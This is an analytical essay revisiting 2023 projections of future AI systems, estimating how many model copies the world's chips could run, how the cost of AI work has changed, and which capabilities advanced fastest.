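Unlike DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. It is the same size as V3 but writes long chains of thought, so the lower rows are a better guide to it. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much computation as pretraining, which raises the overhang by the same percentage. If a developer used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the overhang would double.

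DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3 but has about 50 times the overhang. Steinhardt's method, before his adjustment for scarce text, would predict about 44,000 years for a training run of this size. The actual overhang is almost four times that because DeepSeek trained a small model on a lot of text. The model could therefore reason for up to about four times as long before its capacity fell below the 2023 prediction. If it used ten times as many tokens per hour of work, capacity would fall to about 40 per cent of that prediction.

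### Why heavy use favours smaller models

DeepSeek trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter, 20 times the rule of thumb. If r is the number of training tokens per parameter, training takes 6rN² FLOP, and the overhang in tokens is:

3D = √(1.5 × r × C)

For a fixed training budget, the overhang rises with the square root of r, so a ratio 20 times higher makes the overhang about 4.5 times larger. This comparison is approximate because Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from dense models. DeepSeek-V3 also stores information from training in the 634 billion parameters it doesn't use for a given token.

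Longer reasoning gives developers a reason to train even smaller models on even more text. According to the formula in an appendix to Ord's essay for Forethought, halving a model's size and doubling its training text leaves the training computation unchanged but halves the computation per token when the model is used, so the total computation saved grows with the number of tokens users need.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, at the limit, 16 times the training computation could produce a smaller model that performs as well and needs a fifth of the computation to run. Any given set of chips could then run five times as many copies, which would offset reasoning only five times as long. The overhang would rise 80-fold, which is more than the 30-fold increase in reasoning length, but a factor of 16 in that rise comes only from using more computation in training.

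The overhang has become less useful for this reason. It compares the compute needed to train a model with the compute needed to run it, so it also rises when training takes more compute. An estimate of how many copies can run at once is more reliable if it starts from the number of chips available.

### What the world's chips could serve

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world could generate with the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, together about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

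A rack of 72 GB200s would need about a millisecond of arithmetic to read an input of 8,000 tokens and about half a millisecond to write 1,000 tokens. A busy rack could therefore complete a request every 1.5 milliseconds, which is about 670,000 output tokens a second. The 2023 estimates of how many copies could run ignored reading, which takes two-thirds of that arithmetic.

Real chips are slower than this. Epoch AI calibrated its full model against 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips reached 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated memory speed. This lowered its estimate from 640,000 tokens a second per rack to 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the 21,000 GB300 racks would bring the total to 20 billion.

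Nvidia's benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists DeepSeek-R1 at 486,141 tokens a second on 72 GB200s, which suggests that the figure per rack is realistic for short inputs. The hardware was tuned for the test, so an ordinary provider would probably get less. On the same number of chips, gpt-oss-120b reached 879,542 tokens a second, only 1.8 times as many, although it has a seventh as many active parameters. Making a model smaller therefore increases the number of copies by less than the 2N rule implies.

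The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into human-speed workers and then allows for longer reasoning.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Workers at 30,000 tokens per hour of work | At 300,000 | At 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 240 million | 80 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 720 million | 72 million | 24 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million | 6 million | 2 million |

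Input length matters as much as the length of the reasoning. Capacity falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, partly because the chips have more input to process and partly because attention takes more computation and memory in long contexts.

Agents usually belong in the lower rows. Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and sessions can reach several hundred thousand. According to Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), long agent sessions now account for most of the work that providers' chips do.

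The last row is probably too pessimistic for these sessions, though. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens. An agent's next request mostly repeats the last one, and providers cache the keys and values for the repeated part. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues used for a new benchmark, over 95 per cent of the input was already cached. At that rate, a request with 128,000 input tokens leaves fewer than 6,400 to process, although the chips still have to read the cache from memory for every token they generate.

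### Newer chips suit agents better

Epoch AI later built an index for this kind of work. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* explains that the index compares chips by their memory and the speed of communication between them, as well as by FLOP per second. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used the index to estimate the capacity of all the AI chips sold by then. Their capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their peak arithmetic speed had grown only 2.6-fold.

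*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Under these conditions, a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has eight times the capacity of an H200 from the previous generation. As a result, Blackwell chips provide about half of the world's peak arithmetic speed but 73 per cent of its capacity for agents.

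Estimates that count only FLOP, as Steinhardt's did, therefore understate the growth in how many agents the world can run. But the 4.6-fold rise comes from a model of the chips, and when Epoch AI tested the model's predictions with Kimi K3, GB300s ran at only about half the predicted speed. Growth will probably also slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 only 2.2-fold.

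### Is there enough capacity, or too much?

In its May study, Epoch AI projected that the supply of tokens from a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing much faster. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and the estimated total for all providers had grown by about the same factor. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year.

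These proxies for demand are weak because the totals mix input with output and small models with large ones, and providers changed their prices over the same period. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Those engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply that with inputs of 8,000 or 25,000 tokens, but possibly not with 128,000. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of using large models, and most users to move to smaller ones.

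*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. If the chips ran the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can run for 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so that is about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once.

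The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session and compare its hours with a person's. This comparison implies a value for h. A session that writes 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour, so counting that as an hour of human work sets h at about four times Steinhardt's figure. Li and Bye warn that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

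They also doubt that customers will pay for so many agents. If only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the October estimate includes two more years of chip production. A shortage in 2026 could still turn into a surplus in 2028, which would force prices down or leave some chips idle.

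### How much one developer can run

No single developer could use all this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI labs together probably used less than half. The rest went to other uses, such as smaller developers' models and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Many chips had also been sold but were not yet running.

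OpenAI's share gives a rough idea of how many copies a leading developer could run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), or about a fifth of the computing power of the Blackwell chips in the May study. If OpenAI's chips ran models as efficiently as the Blackwell chips, they could support about 500 million human-speed workers on Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, or 13 million with long ones.

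About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, which leaves enough for 250 million or 6.5 million copies. If each hour of work takes ten times as many tokens, these numbers fall to 25 million and 650,000. Steinhardt's projection of 1.8 million copies is inside this range, even though it was for 2030. One reason is that his projection implied a model with about 9 trillion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 uses less than 1/200 as many per token. OpenAI's best models may well be larger than Kimi, so it could run fewer copies of them.

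### Would the first human-level systems be scarce?

The number of copies affects how much a new model can change as soon as it is ready. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about the likely number of the first human-level systems, illustrates how large the effect could be. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so 100 million systems as productive as the average worker would come close to doubling its workforce. If the systems needed so much computation that developers could run only a few, very little would change at first.

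Ord argues in his Forethought essay that inference scaling makes the second outcome more likely. If a model reached human level by using 100 times as much computation per task, the chips that trained it could do only 1 per cent as many tasks. The first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, their developers couldn't use profits to rent more chips and run more copies, and researchers and governments would have time to study the systems before they had much effect on the economy.

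GovAI's version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, words some of his other claims more cautiously, but its abstract still states without qualification that more inference would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

The figure of 1 per cent depends on what the developer would have done instead of using more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, so 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pretraining. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 25 times the computation would be five times as large, so the same chips could run only a fifth as many copies. The reasoning model therefore does 5 per cent as much work as the larger model would, not 1 per cent.

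If the developer had to buy 25 times as many chips to train the larger model, however, it could then use them to run five times as many copies as before, and the reasoning model would do only 0.2 per cent as much work as the larger one. The 5 per cent figure is more realistic, because developers have so far bought the chips even without training much larger models. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, while most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

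It also means that a developer has far more compute than it used to train its latest model. Final training runs probably took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, while serving users took half, about ten times as much. That alone is enough to offset reasoning ten times as long. Existing products use most of that capacity, though, so a model released today can't use all of it.

### Thinking during training

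Ord's argument applies when developers spend the extra inference on users' questions. They can also spend it in training, where the model's long reasoning produces training data for a better model. In the formula for the overhang, inference spent on users raises h, and inference spent in training raises C. If the better model needs no more tokens than the old one, the number of copies doesn't fall.

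One way to do this, similar to Steinhardt's earlier suggestion, is to pretrain the next model on a reasoning model's best proofs and programs. Ord thinks pretraining could then start growing again.

He is more interested in a method that DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. DeepMind started with a network that suggested moves without looking ahead. A tree search that called this network thousands of times found better moves than the network could suggest alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none.

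If the same method worked for language models, a developer could train a model to directly answer questions that once required it to reason at length. Users would get more capable models without paying for longer chains of thought. Ord thinks this could also speed up progress. He thinks companies could do it privately, so the public might not know how capable the best models had become.

AlphaGo Zero also suggests a limit. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Training had made the network about as skilled as a professional playing on intuition, but most of its advantage over people still came from searching during the game. Go also suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won. Ord notes that with language models, the improvement may stop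 early, or each round may need a much larger model.

### How quickly the numbers recover

Falling costs weaken Ord's argument over time. Replying to him in February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year (summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year*, 2026). If the amount of work a developer's chips can do grows by the same factor, that growth would make up for reasoning 30 times as long in one and a half to two years, and for reasoning 100 times as long in two to three years.

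The condition matters because providers can also lower prices by accepting smaller profits, which doesn't let the same chips do more work. Some of the fall also comes from cheaper chips, which give a developer more copies only if it buys more hardware. The rate of decline also varies widely by capability level. But smaller models catch up quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August.

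Ord's claim is about the first human-level systems, so a shortage of copies that ends quickly doesn't contradict it. The disagreement is over how useful a temporary shortage would be. Two years might give governments enough time to prepare, but a few months probably wouldn't. By the time today's best models are cheap to run, developers will have released better ones that again need a lot of computation, so copies of the newest model could remain scarce even as the total work models can do keeps rising.

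### How many agents are actually at work?

Few counts of agents in use exist, and those are much smaller than the theoretical totals. Anthropic's most-used internal research platform reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once in 2026. At 35 tokens a second each, they would write about a million tokens a second. Running that many on Kimi K2.6 would take two or three GB200 racks with short inputs, or about 100 racks of Blackwell chips with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's models may be much larger, but at the end of 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the low number. The count also leaves out agents on other internal platforms and all those run by Anthropic's customers.

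Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that probably includes input. If its models process eight input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, they generate about 130 million output tokens a second, roughly the number that 16 million people would produce by thinking. Many of these tokens are in summaries of search results, so the total doesn't correspond to 16 million people's work.

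Meta's use is closer to ordinary work. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. At Steinhardt's rate, a person thinking for eight hours would use 240,000 tokens, so on the 2023 assumptions each employee had the equivalent of four extra people at work. If an hour of work takes ten times as many tokens, that falls to less than half a person.

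These figures may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the supply of chips would end the monthly doubling well before then.

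## Did AI work become cheaper or dearer?

The 2023 projections assumed that a task took a fixed number of tokens, so the price of a token was enough to give the price of the work. With reasoning models the number of tokens varies, and customers also pay for attempts that fail:

cost of a finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

A task can become more expensive while tokens get cheaper, or the other way round. Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7 per cent a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because the studies hold different things fixed when measuring price.

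### The price of a token

Studies find the fastest price falls when they fix a level of performance and track the token price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, found that the price of a million tokens at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold per year. These models answered without long reasoning, so the price of a token was a fair guide to the price of an answer.

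Token prices are now a worse guide to the cost of AI work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI that token prices at a given level of performance were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI has since written that this price series isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is probably more vulnerable than most to developers training their models to score well on the tests.

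Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and calculated two kinds of price index. One, a matched-model index, compares each model's price with its price a month earlier. By that measure, token prices fell only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Providers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this index does not measure the improvement.

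To include it, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks and fitted this equation:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price changes at a given capability. This index fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price rose by 7 per cent a year over the same months, so the whole fall came from the models on sale getting better.

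The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February 2025, when the data first included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when it first included GPT-5 mini and nano. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, lowers the annual fall from 40 to 35 per cent.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that developers had trained on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the gaps between their capability scores, on which the price index depends. Across both sets of benchmarks and three ways of handling errors in the scores, the central estimates run from 29 to 59 per cent a year.

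All of these are list prices, calculated with three input tokens for each output token. Coding agents read far more input per output token, and providers often charge less for cached input, so Zhu's index is a poor guide to what an agent costs.

### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, accounted for longer reasoning by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived price lists from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted a curve for the log of this cost as a function of the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date gives the change in cost over time at a constant score.

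Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond and on a mock AIME fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The researchers think this is because developers also design models for other goals, such as speed.

For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, the average fall in price looked similar, but the estimate is based on only 21 prices for 19 models and is uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall at all. This matters because customers use agents most heavily for software.

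Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and some from competition between providers. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights. Any company can run these, so providers have less room to charge much more than the hardware costs. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they found an improvement of about 3-fold a year. Only this part reduces the computation a task needs and so lets a fixed set of chips do more work.

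Token prices alone can mislead, as one of Epoch AI's examples shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million tokens. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about fivefold over a year, which is at the lower end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

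The saving on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles appears to be much larger, but the starting figure is less clear. In December 2024 OpenAI showed an early version of o3 that scored far above earlier models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a report that it cost $3,000 to run, but it is unclear from their wording whether this covered one puzzle or the whole set. ARC Prize later verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The cost per puzzle therefore fell by a factor of about 5,800 if the $3,000 was for one puzzle, or about 58 if it was for a hundred. Gemini also scored higher, so the saving at a constant score would be larger still. But these puzzles are not typical of the work people want done, so the fall is weak evidence about prices elsewhere.

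### The cheapest route to an answer

The most current estimates are in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published in September 2026. According to a Portuguese summary, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the tokens it used and their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter from 2023 onward, which Epoch AI gives as 13-fold a year.

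Costs fell faster in mathematics (50 to 52 per cent a quarter, or 16-fold to 19-fold a year) than in games (39 to 43 per cent a quarter, or 7-fold to 9-fold a year). They also fell faster for newly reached levels of performance. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66 per cent a quarter when a model had just reached it for the first time, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would amount to falls of 75-fold and less than 5-fold.

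Their GPQA Diamond example is near the fast end of the range. A version of o3 answered 81.25 per cent of the questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in price. Pplware calls the earlier model o3 but gives the release date of o3-mini.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of decline varied. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Any single figure for the fall in AI prices therefore depends heavily on the mix of new and old capabilities it averages.

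Part of the early fall in price may come from lower profit margins rather than lower costs. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the researchers' suggestion, which they didn't test, that a developer can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. To the extent that this is true, the fall in price doesn't mean the same chips can do more work.

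Few customers will save as much as these figures suggest. The calculation assumes that customers switch to the cheapest adequate model for every task as soon as it appears. It also assumes that test scores measure useful work, although developers may have trained their models specifically to do well on these tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the data begin only in 2023 and Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier part of its chart.

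| Held constant | Measure | Period | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | List price per token (Zhu) | January 2025 – July 2026 | 7% cheaper |
| Capability | List price per token (Zhu) | January 2025 – July 2026 | 40% cheaper |
| Test score | Cost of running the test (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 – late 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Test score | Cheapest cost per question (Epoch AI) | 2023 – 2026 | 13 times cheaper |

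The price of even the cheapest tokens fell much more slowly than the figures in the last two rows. Zhu tracked the lowest price among models in roughly the top quarter of capability as of January 2025, and it fell by 57 per cent a year, or 2.3-fold. The periods and thresholds differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that newer models need fewer tokens to reach a given score, as they do on FrontierMath.

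### What if the buyer doesn't choose the cheapest model?

Most customers don't choose the cheapest option, so it would be useful to know how the price of a completed task has changed across the market. Zhu tried to measure this by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then applying the same adjustment for capability. Zhu has withdrawn the result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

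Whether the price of a task rises or falls depends on the time window used. With all the data pooled from April 2025 onwards, the price rises by 36 per cent a year. With seven-month windows, which give results from September 2025, it more than doubles. With thirteen-month windows, which give results only from March 2026, it falls by 38 per cent. Each of the three 95 per cent intervals includes both a rise and a fall.

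The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a newer measurement of token use. If a provider made a model's reasoning more concise during 2025, the series couldn't show it. The data also can't be used to test the 13-fold fall, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a given score in Emberson and Roodman's study.

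The cost of testing new models is a rough guide to how costs change for buyers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark, regardless of the score, had stayed level or risen. For SWE-bench Verified, it tended to rise by about 10 per cent a year, and testing some models cost thousands of dollars. They attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning, which offset the savings from the falling price of a given level of performance.

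The price of getting last year's results therefore fell to a small fraction of what it had been, but people who moved to each new model paid about as much as before or more. Steinhardt's projections concerned the best model of 2030, so the relevant cost is that of using the newest model.

### Are the best agents becoming too expensive?

Longer tasks make costs harder to compare, because a day's work ought to cost more than an hour's. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord therefore calculated an hourly rate. He took the cost of a task at a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is METR's measure of the longest task the model can complete half the time, and divided it by the time the task takes a skilled person. If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its rate is $10 an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

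Ord used a METR chart that plots several models' time horizons against cost, with both axes logarithmic. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs each model until extra computation stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. On the chart, each constant hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines further to the left represent lower rates. The leftmost line that touches a model's curve therefore gives that model's cheapest rate, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond it, cost rises faster than the time horizon. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10 per cent increase in cost lengthens the time horizon by only 1 per cent.

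A human software engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5's rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

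Half the attempts at that horizon fail. If the customer could recognise failures for free and try again, o3 would cost an average of $700 per hour's worth of finished work. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

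Ord's evidence is weaker than it appears from his headline figures. METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models on o1, an expensive model, and Ord himself suspected that the estimates were several times too high. If o3 cost a third as much, its rate at the limit would be about $117, slightly less than the engineer's. The correlation is also based on only a handful of models, and the expensive ones with long horizons are OpenAI's.

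Another reason to expect the method to overstate costs is that the amounts on METR's chart are spending limits, and an agent often finishes a task for less. A model's time horizon also depends on its successes on tasks longer than the horizon. A model may therefore need a limit high enough for a four-hour task to reach a two-hour horizon, but Ord's calculation divides that limit by two hours. This error can differ from model to model, so both the level and the trend of costs are uncertain.

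According to Epoch AI, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that an agent's cost should be judged against the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $6, when a person would charge $120. Its successor does eight-hour tasks for $48, when a person would charge $960. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but it is still 5 per cent of what the person would charge. Progress like this could continue for a long time without making agents uneconomical. If the successor costs $480 instead, its share of the human cost has risen from 5 to 50 per cent, and one more doubling of that share would make it as expensive as the person.

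This is a good reply to anyone who infers from rising bills alone that agents will become unaffordable. It doesn't fully answer Ord, because he uses an hourly rate, which already accounts for longer tasks. By his numbers, agents' cost was rising as a share of human cost, though measurements would be needed to confirm those numbers.

### How long would a high price last?

Even if the first agents to do a task cost too much, Epoch AI expects the price to fall quickly. In its example, the first agent able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Developers can lower the price by training a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, shortening the reasoning, making each token cheaper to generate and buying better chips.

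The wait until an agent costs no more than a person is:

years = log(agent's cost / person's cost) / log(annual fall in cost)

If costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, Ord's figure of $350 an hour would reach $120 in five and a half to eight months. If half the attempts fail, it would take nine to thirteen months. So both authors can be right about o3. It could be too expensive at its limit, and a model that did the same work affordably could follow within about a year.

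Ord and Epoch AI disagree more seriously about the future. If the best agents' hourly rate, as a multiple of the human rate, triples each year while the cost of any given capability falls sevenfold each year, then each year's new capability would take about seven months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Epoch AI's argument rules out permanently high costs for any one capability, but not this growing delay. The delay grows only if the best agents' cost relative to humans is rising, and Ord's chart has too little data to establish that.

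Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in costs could slow. Models below some size may be unable to do general work as agents, however they are trained. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs measured that way may be falling faster than the cost of real work.

To settle the dispute, someone would need to run successive models on the same long tasks with the same software around them, and record the actual cost of every attempt, including failures. Testing each model at several spending limits would show where extra money stops helping. Paying people to do the same tasks would give the human cost directly. If the agents' cost at the limit of their ability, as a fraction of the human cost, rises from one release to the next, Ord is right about the trend. Repeating the tasks a year later with cheaper models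 would show how long the high price lasted. Ord thinks METR could do much of this fairly easily.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

There is already some evidence that people with access to the best agents find them worth a lot of money. OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

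Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced OpenAI's chart, puts the figure for the median researcher at close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The rise from April to late August is about three and a half doublings in four to five months, a little slower than the monthly doubling that Epoch AI found for OpenAI's researchers in October.

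These figures measure how much the researchers used, so they don't show that each task became more expensive. Zhu's index of token prices was roughly flat from January to July 2026, which suggests that most of the growth came from using more tokens. OpenAI also doesn't pay its own list prices. Its researchers are limited in practice by how much of the company's computing power they can take from other uses.

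OpenAI's figures allow a rough lower bound on the hourly cost. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day per researcher. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. That comes to at least $38 for each hour that an agent runs, if the two figures cover the same people and dates. Ord's rates are for hours of human work, so they aren't comparable with this one. An agent may do more or less in an hour than a person would, and some of what it does is useless.

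### A score needs a budget beside it

A test score now depends on both the model and how much the evaluator spends running it. Stewart reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, cost $2,600 and kept an AI system working for 19 days without human help. An evaluator who capped spending at $260 per run would have stopped this one at a tenth of its eventual cost and might have recorded a failure. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of their tests with the scores.

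A budget makes results easier to compare, but it matters whether it is set in dollars or tokens. If tokens get cheaper, $10 buys more of them, and an unchanged older model can score higher. A dollar budget therefore measures progress in price and ability together, which is what customers want to know. A token budget comes closer to measuring ability alone, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

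Charts of scores against cost are also easy to misread. In an essay in *The Scaling Series*, Ord argues that such charts for o1 and o3 seemed to show steady progress from extra computation, when the returns were poor and typical of brute force. The charts mislead because their cost axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. If a model scores 20 per cent at $1 a question and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in spending, the chart shows a straight line rising to 80 per cent at $1,000, even though the first 20-point gain costs an extra $9 a question and the last costs an extra $900.

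The same axis can make a newer model look better than it is. If its maker tests it with a hundred times the budget, its point will be higher and further to the right but may still lie on an extension of the old model's line. Ord saw little evidence of improvement between o1 and o3 for this reason. A better model would score higher for the same money, or reach the same score for less, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

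However, a logarithmic axis suits a market in which prices fall by a constant multiple each year. If the cost of a given score falls tenfold a year, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 in three years, and each tenfold step along the axis corresponds to one year of waiting. A very expensive result can then be an early sign of what will soon be cheap. Emberson and Roodman found that the fall slows with time, so the last steps would probably take longer than the first.

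## Which capabilities advanced fastest, and had the 2023 reasoning picked them out?

Steinhardt didn't expect GPT2030 to be equally useful for all work. He thought it would have the most effect on tasks that met three conditions:

- GPT2030 is good at the skills involved, compared with people.
- Any outside data the task needs is quick to collect, unlike data from costly physical experiments.
- The task divides into parts that the model can do reliably, or has a clear, automatic measure of success that can steer the model.

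Mathematics research met all of Steinhardt's criteria, because people do it by thinking and writing, and can tell when they have proved a theorem. He estimated that the United States had only 3,000 mathematicians, and thought GPT2030 could produce at least ten times their annual output every few days. Hacking also qualified, because an attacker can easily see whether an attack has worked. In machine-learning research, he expected models to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction and judged the findings.

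### Automatic checks as a cause of progress

In June 2023 Steinhardt treated automatic feedback mainly as an aid to using a finished model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also made it a way to improve the model itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million automatically checked attempts in 198 hours. At an hour per attempt, an expert would have needed about 2,650 years of full-time work to mark them. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice on tasks that a program can mark, and should expect faster progress on them.

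Steinhardt had recognized this for hacking. He wrote that a model could design and test attacks on open-source code, train on the results, and become very good at hacking before it interacted with an outside system. He didn't extend the idea to mathematics or to programming in general.

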